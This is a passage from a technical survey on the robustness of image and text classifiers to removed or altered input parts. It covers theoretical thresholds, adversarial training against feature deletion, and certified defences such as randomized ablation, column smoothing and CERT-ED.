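Delgosha and colleagues found a sharp threshold for how many of an input's d values an attacker must change to defeat every classifier. If the number of changed values, k, grows more slowly than √d, a suitable classifier does as well in the limit as if there were no attacker. This classifier calculates how strongly each value supports one label over the other, discards the k strongest on each side and adds up the rest. If k grows faster than √d, no classifier can do better than guessing.

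Their attacker can replace a value with anything, but both halves of the result also hold for removal. The classifier that withstands arbitrary replacements also withstands replacement by a fixed fill. For the other half, let p₊(v) and p₋(v) be the probability densities of a value v under the two labels. When the label is +1, the attacker removes each value for which p₊ is larger with probability 1 − p₋(v)/p₊(v). When the label is −1, the attacker does the same with the roles reversed. The remaining values then have the same distribution under both labels, so they carry no information about the label. The two densities differ by an amount proportional to 1/√d, so the attacker needs on the order of √d removals.

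The voting example is a small version of this attack. Removing one in three supporting votes turns a 60 to 40 majority into a 40 to 40 tie. So when evidence consists of many weak, independent clues, a classifier can be vulnerable to chosen removals even if it combines the clues correctly. An image of a dog is different because a few of its patches may be enough to identify the animal.

Freedom to choose the new values matters more for other classifiers. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under ℓ₀ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, point out that a single changed value defeats any linear classifier, because the attacker can make it as large as necessary. Removing a part only subtracts that part's contribution, so k removals subtract at most k times the largest contribution.

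*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples with Small Hamming Distance* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) argues that altering a few chosen pixels can change a deep network's answer. Hamming distance is the number of positions in which two inputs differ. The networks in the paper are piecewise linear, so a small step changes the class scores in proportion to the pixel changes. With m classes, adjusting about m pixels is usually enough to move all m scores in a chosen direction. The attack repeats such steps with the same pixels, so the number of altered pixels stays at about m however much their values change. On a network that classifies 784-pixel images of handwritten digits into ten classes, Shamir and colleagues changed the answer to any other digit by altering the same 11 pixels.

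The argument requires pixel values without upper or lower limits, as Shamir and colleagues acknowledge. It also relies on tuning each value precisely, whereas removing a pixel replaces it with a single fixed value. The argument therefore helps explain why overwriting a patch had a much larger effect than hiding one in the experiments described earlier, but it explains little about the effect of hiding.

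### Errors close to almost every input

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, reach a conclusion that doesn't depend on the classifier. They assume that inputs consist of n blocks drawn independently of one another. A known result called concentration of measure says that in such a space, any set of inputs with a reasonable share of the probability is close to almost every other input. They apply it to the set of misclassified inputs. If the classifier's error rate is ε, the share of inputs that lie within b changed blocks of a misclassified one is at least

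1 − e^(−b²/n) / ε.

When the input has 196 blocks and the classifier's error rate is 20%, at least 57% of inputs are within 22 block changes of an error, and at least 99% are within 35. These distances grow with the square root of the number of blocks, so the share of the input that has to change falls as the number of blocks rises. With 150,528 blocks and the same error rate, 99% of inputs are within 970 block changes of an error, which is 0.6% of the blocks.

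The theorem uses the error-region definition, so the classifier is wrong about the altered inputs. It applies to any classifier that makes some errors to begin with, whatever its architecture or training.

The theorem's main weakness for images is that it assumes independence, while neighbouring patches share much of their content. Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether natural images are concentrated in the required sense. The nearest misclassified input may also contain new content, such as a patch of water where the original had grass, which removal can't produce. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a harmful mask exists, even when the blocks are independent.

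*Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) gives algorithms that find such nearby errors in polynomial time for any distribution with independent blocks. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) starts from an attack that goes through the blocks and changes one only if this raises the estimated chance of reaching an error by about 1/√n or more. That attack needs an error rate above roughly 1/√n, and the 2019 paper obtains optimal bounds for smaller error rates. These algorithms look for a change of order √n, which may be much larger than the smallest harmful change, so they are consistent with the earlier finding that the smallest one is hard to compute.

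### Predictive but fragile features

Theories based on the number of dimensions leave out what the classifier has learned. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers are vulnerable because they rely on patterns that predict the class but that small changes can reverse.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. For labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an adversary makes the worst permitted change to each input. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not penalize a classifier for using non-robust features.

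In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image very slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that wrong class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled throughout. They trained new classifiers on it and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels. They chose the new class at random in one version and by a fixed rule based on the original class in the other. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

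| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet reduced to nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random new label | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, new label set by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. The new classifiers must have learned from the tiny alterations, and what they learned worked on unaltered images. The fixed rule makes this a strict test, because a classifier that relied on the visible animal might learn to label every dog "cat", for instance, and would do worse than chance on the test images.

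Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse. They used a network already trained to resist adversarial changes to construct images that kept the features it relied on but made other features useless. Ordinary training on these images produced classifiers that were accurate and fairly robust. Since the new images had as many pixels as the old ones, high dimension alone can't explain the original vulnerability.

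Their paper reports several objections. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks and from which no good classifier can be learned, so fragile features aren't the only cause. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that fragile features are enough to make a classifier vulnerable. Gabriel Goh found that some of the accuracy in the random-label version may come from robust features that the alterations slightly strengthened. The fixed-rule version avoids this problem because robust features lower the score in that version. Goh also showed that the formal definition includes artificial cases, such as a useful robust feature combined with a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues reply that a classifier trained on such features would have failed on the ordinary test images.

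In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suspected that the fragile features respond to small pieces of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. To check this, they trained classifiers on the relabelled images, then tested them on images constructed so that only robust features were useful. Classifiers that had learned only fragile features should score at chance on these images unless those features also respond to parts of the robust patterns.

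With random labels, the classifiers scored 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10 and 24% to 31% on nine-class ImageNet, where chance is about 11%. In the stricter fixed-rule version, they scored 22% to 24% on ImageNet but only 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, barely above chance. The overlap between fragile and robust features looks real, though the CIFAR-10 evidence is weak. This overlap is also the link most relevant to removal, because a mask can hide a dog's nose but can't produce the faint pixel patterns of an ordinary adversarial example.

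More recent work looks at how networks store these features. A network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of them interfere with one another. Gorton and Lewis (2025) traced adversarial examples to this interference and found that adversarial training reduces superposition. Elimadi (2026) builds on their work in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, training small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Thirty features were strong and 70 were weak, with the weak ones standing for non-robust features. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four settings tested, while ordinary training dropped none at two of those settings.

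The design makes this result less surprising. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the networks minimized squared error, so failing to reconstruct a weak feature added only 1/900 as much error as failing to reconstruct a strong one. Elimadi acknowledges that the toy networks only approximate the original idea, and that they reconstruct their inputs instead of classifying them.

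### Which accounts predict failures under removal

An experimenter can test the additive model by first removing each of the n parts on its own to measure its contribution. The model uses only these contributions to predict how many parts an adversary must remove and how often random masks of any size should succeed. If the classifier fails much earlier or later than predicted, the parts interact or the fill has an effect of its own.

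The model also predicts that an attacker who can split the same removed area across more places will do more harm. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is lower against two small squares than against one larger one, which is consistent with this prediction, but the difference has other causes too.

The √d rule successfully predicts the effect of noise, but it is only an analogy for removal. It suggests why a random change mostly misses the direction that matters, but not how many patches or words an attacker must remove. The concentration theorems do give a number, but they assume independent blocks and an attacker who can insert new content. If a search finds a harmful mask of about √n patches, the result is consistent with the theorems but doesn't confirm them, because they don't rule out a larger or smaller mask.

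Delgosha and colleagues' threshold applies to removal under conditions that few real inputs meet. It is most relevant to inputs with many parts that each carry weak and nearly independent evidence, as a long list of symptoms or purchases might. It also gives a reason to expect that some of the gap between random and chosen removal will remain whatever the training method.

The account based on fragile features explains removal failures mostly after the fact. Its definitions cover removal if the permitted changes are masks, but its experiments used small changes to all the pixels. If a mask over a dog's nose changes the answer, the nose can be called a fragile feature, but so could any other patch if masking it had changed the answer. The account does make one testable prediction. Because different networks learn similar fragile features, a mask that makes one network give a wrong answer should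 often do the same to others. The closest evidence is mixed and concerns masks that preserve an answer. Reduced sentences usually kept their answer in a second network, but sparse sets of pixels usually didn't.

The relabelling experiment could also be adapted to removal. An experimenter would mask each training image so that an ordinary classifier gives a particular wrong answer, label the image with that answer, train a new classifier on the results and test it on intact images. Accuracy well above chance would show that the parts left visible by harmful masks contain patterns that really predict the wrong class. Accuracy at chance would suggest that the wrong answers came from quirks of the first classifier or from the fill used in the masked areas. The new classifier might learn to infer the labels from the shape of the masks, but this couldn't raise its test accuracy, because the test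 images have no masks.

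## Training models to withstand missing parts

In the additive margin model, a classifier is easy to defeat by removal when a few parts carry most of its evidence. Removing parts of the training examples while keeping their labels can discourage this concentration, because it rewards the classifier for using evidence in the remaining parts. Some methods remove parts at random and others remove the most useful ones.

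### A game against an opponent who deletes features

*Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) treats training as a game. The learner chooses the weights of a two-class linear classifier. An opponent who knows the weights then deletes K features, such as pixels or word counts, from each training example by setting them to zero. The opponent may pick different features for each example.

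Suppose an example has features x_j and a correct label y of +1 or −1, and the classifier gives feature j the weight w_j. The feature then contributes c_j = y w_j x_j to the margin, and the classifier is right when the contributions add up to more than zero. The ordinary hinge loss is

[1 − Σ c_j]₊,

where [a]₊ equals a if a is positive and zero otherwise. It penalizes any margin below 1.

Now let α_j be 1 if the opponent deletes feature j and 0 if not. The worst-case hinge loss is

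max [1 − Σ c_j (1 − α_j)]₊, over all choices of α with Σ α_j = K.

Multiplying out the bracket gives 1 − Σ c_j + Σ α_j c_j. The opponent controls only the last sum and makes it as large as possible by deleting the K features with the largest contributions. The worst-case loss is therefore

[1 − Σ c_j + s]₊,

where s is the sum of the K largest contributions.

For example, contributions of 2, 1, 0.5 and −0.5 give a margin of 3 and no loss. With K = 1, the opponent deletes the 2, which leaves a margin of 1 and still no loss. With K = 2, the opponent also deletes the 1, so the margin falls to 0 and the loss is 1.

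There are more than 10^79 ways to delete 50 pixels from a 784-pixel image, but for a linear classifier, sorting the pixels by their contribution to the output is enough to find the most damaging one. This does not work for deep networks, because the contribution of each pixel depends on which others are missing.

The learner minimizes the worst-case loss over the training set plus a penalty on the squared weights. The difficulty is that s is itself the result of a maximization. Globerson and Roweis rewrite it as the smallest possible value of

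Kz + Σ v_j, with v_j ≥ 0 and z + v_j ≥ c_j for every feature j.

In the example with K = 2, setting z = 1, v₁ = 1 and the other v_j to zero gives 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the sum of the two largest contributions. Minimizing over the weights, z and v together is then a quadratic program that standard software can solve. But the program is large, with on the order of 78,400 variables for 100 images of 784 pixels. A support vector machine (SVM), the usual linear classifier trained with hinge loss, has about 884 for the same images.

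Globerson and Roweis also considered a weaker opponent, who must delete the same K features from every example. Training against this opponent is harder because sorting each example's features separately no longer finds the set to delete.

They compared the method with an SVM. In a synthetic test with 20 features, one feature had a weight of 5 in the true rule and the others had −2 each. As they raised the probability of deleting the strong feature from test examples, the SVM's error rose, while the error of the minimax classifier, trained with K = 1, stayed roughly constant.

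In the handwritten-digit experiment, classifiers were trained on 50 images per digit and tested on 12 pairs of digits that an SVM often confused, with up to 150 random pixels deleted from each test image. The minimax classifier lost less accuracy than the SVM. K, the number of deleted pixels it was trained to withstand, was chosen using separate images with as many pixels missing as the test images. The best K was well below the number actually missing. For telling 4 from 7 with 50 pixels missing, the best K was 25.

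Training against a larger K, the number of pixels the opponent can delete, isn't always safer, because the deletions can remove the evidence for the true label. In one illustration, deleting 50 chosen pixels made an eight look very much like a five. Training on that image with the label "eight" pushes the classifier to call a five-like shape an eight.

On a public collection of 4,601 emails, the minimax classifier detected spam better than the SVM even with nothing deleted. Globerson and Roweis suggest that the SVM may have overfitted the 50 training emails. On a second collection, from one author's mailbox, the minimax classifier did better with up to 20 deletions. Beyond that, both classifiers did no better than labeling every email legitimate.

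### Spreading the weight

The squared penalty on weights still allows a classifier to rely mostly on a few features. *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* (Dekel and Shamir, 2008) instead caps the size of every weight at a constant C. If all feature values lie between −1 and 1, deleting K features then lowers the margin by at most KC. Under this cap, a classifier can reach a large margin only by using many features.

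Dekel and Shamir also gave each feature a value representing its importance and limited the total value of the features that the opponent may delete. Training requires the margin to grow with the total value of the remaining features.

They tested this on 1,000 synthetic examples with 20 ordinary features and two exact copies of the label. The label agreed with the ordinary features 80% of the time. With one copy deleted, both their method and an SVM made no errors. With both deleted, the SVM's error rose to 47.7%, close to guessing, while their method's was 22%, just above the best possible rate. But they had specified in advance that the two copies were ten times as valuable to their method as the other features, and they set the budget to exactly enough to delete both.

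They then tested their method on real data. With random deletion, it did better than an SVM and Globerson and Roweis's method at detecting spam and at telling the digit 4 from 7. It also did better than the SVM against a greedy adversary that deleted the most valuable features of each test example, but they did not include Globerson and Roweis's method in that test.

In *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009) filled this gap by testing a later version of that method against an adversary, alongside their own method, which caps the weights. The two did equally well on tumour data with 10 features and spam data with 57, and both beat the SVM when features were missing. On two sets of digit images, which have hundreds of pixels, the method with capped weights was clearly better. They attribute this to redundancy, since spreading the weight helps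 only if other features carry the same information.

The digit results depend on how Dekel and colleagues limited the adversary. They gave informative pixels higher values, so deleting them used up more of the adversary's budget. When they gave all pixels the same value, which amounts to counting the pixels removed, even an adversary with a small budget "completely" devastated every classifier, including theirs, on one of the digit sets.

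### Training on random deletion

In *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014) trained classifiers to do well on average over random masks, rather than against the worst mask. The direct way to do this is to add many randomly damaged copies of each example to the training set. They showed that for some linear classifiers, one can calculate the average loss over infinitely many copies exactly, without making any.

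Suppose each feature disappears with probability q, and the features that remain are divided by 1 − q so that their average value stays the same. For a squared loss, the average over all masks is

(w·x − y)² + (q / (1 − q)) Σ w_j² x_j²,

where w·x is the classifier's score for the intact example. The added term comes from the variance of the score under random deletion. It favours spreading the weight. If two identical features share a weight of 1 equally, the term is half as large as when one of them carries it all, because 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Average-case training thus produces some of the density that Dekel and Shamir wanted, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of training examples.

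Van der Maaten and colleagues tested the method on all ten digits, with 60,000 training images. When half of the pixels were missing from the test images, it cut the error by 40% to 60%, depending on the loss function. The version with logistic loss beat the minimax method of Globerson and Roweis at every level of deletion. The minimax method improved only modestly on ordinary training with hinge loss. Van der Maaten and colleagues conclude that training for the average case is better than training for the worst case when features are missing at test time.

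That conclusion holds only for random removal, because the test pixels were deleted at random. The result doesn't show which classifier would better resist an adversary. Two hypothetical classifiers, each reading ten features, show how the answer can differ between random and adversarial removal.

- Classifier A relies on one feature. It is always right when that feature is present and guesses between two classes when it is missing.
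- Classifier B combines all ten features. It is right on 90% of inputs whichever single feature is missing, and wrong on the other 10%.

Suppose classifier A scores 95% when one feature is removed at random but 50% when an adversary chooses the feature, while classifier B scores 90% in both cases. Average-case training would select A, and minimax training would select B.

Dekel and colleagues argue that a classifier trained to tolerate adversarial removal can also handle less deliberate removal. This is true of B, whose accuracy is no lower under random removal, but A is still the better choice if all removals are random.

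### Random occlusion in deep networks

The most common form of random deletion when training image networks is to cover squares of the images. This improved accuracy on small images such as those in CIFAR-10, but earlier studies found no gain on ImageNet. One possible reason is that the ImageNet test images have nothing covered, so tolerating missing parts doesn't improve test accuracy. Photographers also tend to centre their subject and keep it in full view. Training on covered images may then lower accuracy, because they look unlike the test images.

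Fong and Vedaldi (2019), in *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification*, found that occlusion can raise accuracy on intact ImageNet images if every image in a training batch appears twice, once intact and once partly covered. They divided each image into 16 squares and covered randomly chosen squares with the mean colour. As a control, they trained networks on batches with two intact copies of each image. The table gives percentage accuracy on intact images.

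| Network | Standard training | Two intact copies | One intact copy, one with about half covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.40 | 76.40 | 77.02 |
| VGG16 with batch normalization | 74.11 | 74.95 | 75.02 |
| VGG16 | 71.75 | 72.37 | 72.22 |
| AlexNet | 56.39 | 57.34 | 56.59 |

ResNet50 gained 0.62 points from the covered copies and nothing from extra intact copies. The other three networks gained mainly from training on each image twice. AlexNet, the oldest and weakest, lost accuracy when half of each copy was covered and did best when only a tenth was covered. Fong and Vedaldi conclude that only a powerful enough network benefits from training on covered images.

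Including both a covered and an intact copy of each image in the same batch mattered. When batches instead contained a random mix of covered and intact images, without both copies of each, ResNet50 mostly did worse than with standard training. The experiments measured accuracy only on intact images, so they don't show how much the training improved tolerance of missing parts.

Patch dropout leaves out the tokens of randomly chosen patches while training a vision transformer. This also saves computation, since with 98 tokens instead of 196, each attention layer compares a quarter as many pairs. However, dropping patches may be too mild a change to make a network much more robust. In the comparison on RVT-B described earlier, training with dropped patches lowered the error on corrupted images by less than half as much as replacing patches with noise did.

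### Choosing which patches to hide during training

The deep-learning counterpart of the 2006 game is to train on harmful masks. Greedy Cutout searches for these masks directly, which takes many extra runs of the classifier for each training image. Guo and colleagues instead trained a small second network to choose the patches to mask, which takes one run of that network per image.

They first measured how much accuracy depends on which patches are hidden. They hid a fixed share of the patches behind noise, drew 100 random masks for each ImageNet image and plotted the distribution of accuracy. For RVT-Ti, a small transformer that scores 79.2% on intact images, accuracy ranged from about 60% to 75%. The plot probably separates each image's more harmful masks from its less harmful ones, because averages over 50,000 images with independent masks would differ by well under one point. Even the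 worst of 100 random masks is only a weak test of adversarial removal.

In their training method, the second network picks 10% of the patches and replaces them with noise. The classifier then minimizes

(loss on the intact image) + λ × (difference between its features for the intact and damaged images),

where the difference is an average over the attention layers and λ is a small constant. The second network learns to make this difference as large as possible. It tends to hide key parts of the object, such as a dog's eyes.

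After training, RVT-Ti's accuracy under the 100 random masks was clearly higher and varied much less. To find out how much the choice of patches contributed, Guo and colleagues trained FAN-B-Hybrid, another transformer, in four ways.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Mean corruption error on ImageNet-C (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact images only | 83.9 | 46.1 |
| Intact and damaged images | 84.1 | 45.8 |
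| Stable features, random patches | 84.1 | 45.6 |
| Stable features, chosen patches | 84.2 | 44.5 |

The error fell by 1.6 points, 1.1 of which came from choosing which patches to hide. But ImageNet-C tests other kinds of damage, so the table provides little evidence about missing patches. Guo and colleagues hid patches to improve robustness in general.

NESA's training, described earlier, applies a similar idea to the tokens of heart recordings.

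### Training on rectangles filled by an attacker

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) let the attacker choose both where to cover an image and what to put there. They wanted to protect networks against objects such as stickers on a stop sign or patterned glasses worn to fool face recognition. Standard adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with small changes to every pixel, did poorly against such objects. When patterned frames covered 6.5% of the image, the best network trained this way recognized fewer than 40% of faces under strong attacks.

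Wu and colleagues therefore trained on images with an adversarial rectangle, which they computed in two steps:

1. Slide a plain grey rectangle over the image and keep the position with the highest loss.
2. Fix the rectangle there and adjust its pixels by gradient steps to raise the loss further.

Step 1 searches for the worst single mask, as McCoyd and colleagues did on digits. Moving a 100 by 50 rectangle one pixel at a time over a 224 by 224 image gives 21,875 positions. A faster version uses the gradient to select 30 candidate positions and tries only those.

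The training also helped against shapes that weren't rectangles. On stop signs with stickers, the trained network kept more than 90% accuracy under strong attacks, or about 85% when training used the faster search. The best standard defence, which classifies many copies of the image with random noise added and takes a vote, reached slightly more than 60%. The test contained only 40 stop signs, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points, but the difference is much larger than that. On faces, the trained network remained highly robust when an adversarial patch covered 20% of the image.

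Attacks that overwrite a rectangle of the image with misleading content usually do more harm than hiding the same area, so a network trained to resist them would probably also tolerate a blank rectangle of similar size. Its resistance is weaker evidence that it would tolerate many small gaps scattered over the image, because training on a single rectangle doesn't cover them.

### Gains and costs

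Randomly deleting features during training often improves accuracy on intact inputs. On Amazon product reviews, van der Maaten and colleagues reduced errors by up to 22% this way. Deleting 80% to 90% of the features worked best, and errors rose sharply above 90%. The researchers suggest that few words in a review express an opinion, so heavy deletion keeps the classifier from relying on irrelevant words. On CIFAR-10, random deletion lowered the error of a linear classifier with logistic loss from 32.5% to 29.4%.

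Training networks with harmful patches hidden has little effect on their accuracy on intact images. Guo and colleagues' networks gained a few tenths of a point, while Greedy Cutout lowered accuracy slightly. Training against misleading content can reduce accuracy more. Wu and colleagues' traffic-sign network fell from 98.7% to about 95% on the full set of signs. Training their face network against small changes to every pixel lowered its accuracy on intact faces from 98.9% to 90.6%, and to 80.9% when they allowed larger changes.

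Training on random masks improves robustness more in some tests, and training on harmful masks does in others. On digits with random pixels missing, training on random deletion beat training on the worst deletion. Under the worst pair of masks, training on harmful masks with Greedy Cutout beat training on random masks. These studies used very different classifiers, but both results fit the invented example above. A fairer comparison would train one network on random masks and another on harmful masks with the same budget, then test both networks under both kinds of removal.

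Such a comparison should also include undersensitivity. All these methods reward a classifier for keeping its answer, or its internal features, when parts are missing. If a training mask hides the whole object, keeping the original label teaches the classifier to infer the object from its background. Harmful masks hide the whole object more often than random ones do. To reduce undersensitivity in question answering, Chaturvedi and colleagues labeled texts "unknown" when their evidence was missing. Image training could similarly use a target that spreads the probability evenly over the classes for images whose object is fully hidden.

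## Proving how much removal a classifier can withstand

Training on masks can make harmful masks rarer, but a search that covers only some masks can't prove that none remain. Proving this requires a certificate, which shows that no change within a stated limit can alter the prediction on a given input. Welbl and colleagues obtained certificates for text by passing ranges of values through a network, but the ranges loosen with each layer. Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, running it on many randomly altered copies of the input and taking a vote of its predictions. If the alteration is random removal, the network's tolerance of it can be turned into a guarantee against an adversary.

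### Voting over random subsets

In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) keep k randomly chosen parts of an input with d parts and hide the rest. A base classifier, trained on inputs with the same number of parts hidden, predicts a class. They repeat this with many random subsets, and the class predicted most often is the final answer.

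The guarantee comes from counting subsets. There are C(d, k) ways to choose k parts out of d. If an adversary alters r parts, C(d − r, k) of those subsets contain none of them. The base classifier sees exactly what it saw before in these subsets, so its votes there stay the same. The adversary can change votes only in the remaining subsets, whose share is

Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k).

No class can gain or lose more than a share Δ of the votes, so a class with more than 0.5 + Δ of them keeps its majority.

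For an image of 196 patches, with 20 kept and 3 altered,

Δ = 1 − (176 × 175 × 174) / (196 × 195 × 194) = 0.277.

If the winning class has more than 77.7% of the votes, an adversary can't change the prediction by altering any three patches, however it alters them. This guarantee covers all 1,235,780 sets of three patches without testing each one. A smaller share is enough if the other votes are split among several classes, because the winner only has to lead the runner-up by more than 2Δ, or 55.4 percentage points. For example, a prediction with 70% of the votes is also certified if the runner-up has 10%.

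The guarantee covers only the voting classifier. The base model, given the whole image, may still change its answer when one patch disappears. Getting the guarantee therefore requires using the vote, which takes more computation and is usually less accurate. A classifier that always gives the same answer would have the largest possible certificate, so Levine and Feizi's certified accuracy counts only images that are also classified correctly.

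The number of parts kept has to be small. With 98 of 196 patches kept, a single altered patch appears in half of the subsets, so even a unanimous vote certifies nothing. A unanimous vote certifies up to six altered patches with 20 kept, and up to 12 with 10 kept. But the base classifier then sees little of the image. DeiT-B scored 37% with about 20 patches visible. If 37% of all votes are correct, at most 48% of images can have more than 77.7% correct votes, and the true figure is probably much lower. Training on such sparse images should help.

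Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, treating each pixel as a part. The last column shows the largest number of altered pixels for which at least half of the test images have an answer that is both correct and certified.

| Pixels kept | Accuracy on intact images (%) | Median certified pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.90 | 0 |
| 20 | 90.29 | 3 |
| 45 | 96.72 | 8 |
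| 100 | 98.75 | 4 |

On CIFAR-10, keeping 75 of 1,024 pixels gave 78.25% accuracy, compared with 93.02% for an unprotected network, and a median of 7 certified pixels. On ImageNet, keeping 1,000 of 50,176 pixels gave 61.00% accuracy and a median of 16 certified pixels, a sixteenth of the pixels in one 16 by 16 patch.

These figures are lower bounds. When Levine and Feizi attacked the digit classifier that keeps 45 pixels, the attack had to alter 31 pixels in the median image, while the certificate guarantees 8. The smallest harmful change may lie anywhere between the two. The certificates are also statistical, because there are about 4 × 10^73 ways to keep 45 of 784 pixels, too many to check. For each image, Levine and Feizi used 1,000 random subsets to identify the winning class and another 10,000 to estimate its vote, and they report the certificates at 95% confidence.

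The base classifier also needs an input that marks which pixels are missing. Levine and Feizi gave missing pixels a code that no real colour uses, although using the mean colour worked almost as well. A similar method that replaced the hidden pixels with random values certified a median of 4 pixels on the digits, compared with 8 for Levine and Feizi's method.

### A better bound for pure removal

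The threshold of 77.7% allows for an adversary who writes new content into the three patches. If the patches are simply missing, and the classifier can tell which ones, each vote can use 20 patches drawn from the 193 that remain. These subsets make up 72.3% of the original ones. The correct class keeps its majority among them if less than half of that, or 36.1%, of the original votes were wrong, so a vote share above 63.9% is enough.

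The difference between removing and overwriting patches is larger when the vote keeps more of the image. With 98 patches kept, 12.3% of the subsets avoid any given three patches, so if the classifier is correct on more than 93.8% of the subsets, the vote is guaranteed to stay correct when any three patches are removed. There is no guarantee if the adversary can overwrite them instead.

### Votes over blocks and columns

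An adversary who can alter only a single square has less freedom than one who can alter the same number of pixels anywhere. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses this by keeping pixels that lie together. On an 8 by 8 image with a 3 by 3 altered square, four separately chosen pixels include an altered one 46.3% of the time, compared with 25% for a 2 by 2 block.

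They got the best results by keeping one vertical column and hiding everything else. A column of width s can start at any pixel, wrapping around at the edge, so an image w pixels wide has w columns. An altered square m pixels wide touches m + s − 1 of them, and the answer can't change if the winning class leads by more than

2(m + s − 1) votes.

A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide. With columns 4 pixels wide, a 5 by 5 square touches 8 of the 32 columns, so a vote of 25 to 7 gives a certificate but a vote of 23 to 9 doesn't.

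Since there are only 32 columns, the classifier can run on all of them, which makes the certificate exact instead of statistical. This alone raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.38% to 57.36%. The final method certified 57.58% of images against a 5 by 5 square and classified 83.82% of intact images correctly. An earlier method that passed ranges of values through the network certified 30.3% and classified 47.8% of intact images correctly. On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi certified only 13.9% of images against a 42 by 42 square, with 44.6% accuracy on intact images.

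Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, replaced the convolutional base classifier with a vision transformer and dropped the tokens of fully hidden patches. The table gives accuracy in per cent and time for 1,024 images. Wide ResNet is a larger convolutional network, close in size to ViT-B.

| Base classifier and column width | Intact images | Certified, 1% square | Certified, 2% square | Certified, 3% square | Seconds |
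|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 19 pixels | 51.5 | 22.8 | 18.3 | 15.3 | 149.5 |
| ViT-S, 19 pixels | 63.5 | 36.8 | 31.6 | 27.9 | 14.0 |
| Wide ResNet, 19 pixels | 61.4 | 33.3 | 28.1 | 24.1 | 694.5 |
| ViT-B, 19 pixels | 69.3 | 43.8 | 38.3 | 34.3 | 31.5 |
| ViT-B, 37 pixels | 73.2 | 43.0 | 38.2 | 34.1 | 58.7 |
| ViT-B, 19 pixels, every tenth column | 68.3 | 36.9 | 36.9 | 31.4 | 3.2 |

The transformers did better than convolutional networks of similar size. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned every network on images masked except for one column, so unfamiliarity with masked images can't explain the gap. But the networks started from different pretrained versions, which may account for part of it.

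Widening the columns from 19 to 37 pixels means that a 2% square, 32 pixels wide, touches 68 columns instead of 50, so the winning class must lead by more than 136 votes out of 224 instead of 100. Certified accuracy hardly changed because each column also became easier to classify. If the classifier uses only every tenth 19-pixel column, a 1% square and a 2% square both touch at most five columns, so their certified accuracies are the same.

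*Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) divides the leading certified patch defences into this kind of smoothing and pixel masking. PatchCleanser, which uses masking, certified 62.1% of images against a 2% square with a ViT, compared with 38.3% for ViT-B here. Its classifier has to withstand much less removal, because a pair of masks hides at most 16% of the image in that setting, while keeping only a 19-pixel column hides 91.5%. But PatchCleanser's masks have to suit the expected size of the square, while a single vote over columns gives certificates for squares of any size.

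Column votes give little protection against scattered changes. Three separate 16 by 16 patches can affect 3 × 34 = 102 of the 224 column votes, so the winning class would have to lead by more than 204 votes to guarantee the prediction. Voting over random subsets of patches is more useful in that case.

### Certificates for text

Randomized ablation can be applied to text by replacing each hidden word with a mask token. The RanMASK method does this and certifies answers against a limited number of word substitutions. But insertions and deletions shift the later words, so a position-by-position comparison may find differences almost everywhere. Edit distance avoids this by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other.

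Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, certify answers against edits of all three kinds by voting over randomly shortened texts. Their method deletes each word with probability p, closes the gaps and classifies what is left. Suppose two texts differ by r edits. With probability at least p^r, random deletion removes all the words on which they differ, and the remaining words come from what the texts share. A class's vote share can therefore change by at most 1 − p^r. If the winning class leads by g, the answer is safe against

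r = log_p(1 − g/2)

edits, rounded down. With p = 0.9 and a vote of 96% to 4%, g is 0.92 and r is 5.

Even a unanimous vote certifies at most 3 edits at a deletion rate of 80%, 6 at 90% and 13 at 95%. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on shortened texts and used it as the base classifier. The table compares their median certified radius, in edits, with these limits. Each row uses the best of the three deletion rates they tried.

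| Texts | Average words | Deletion rate | RoBERTa accuracy (%) | CERT-ED accuracy (%) | Median radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 80% | 94.84 | 93.33 | 2 | 3 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.47 | 88.26 | 2 | 6 |
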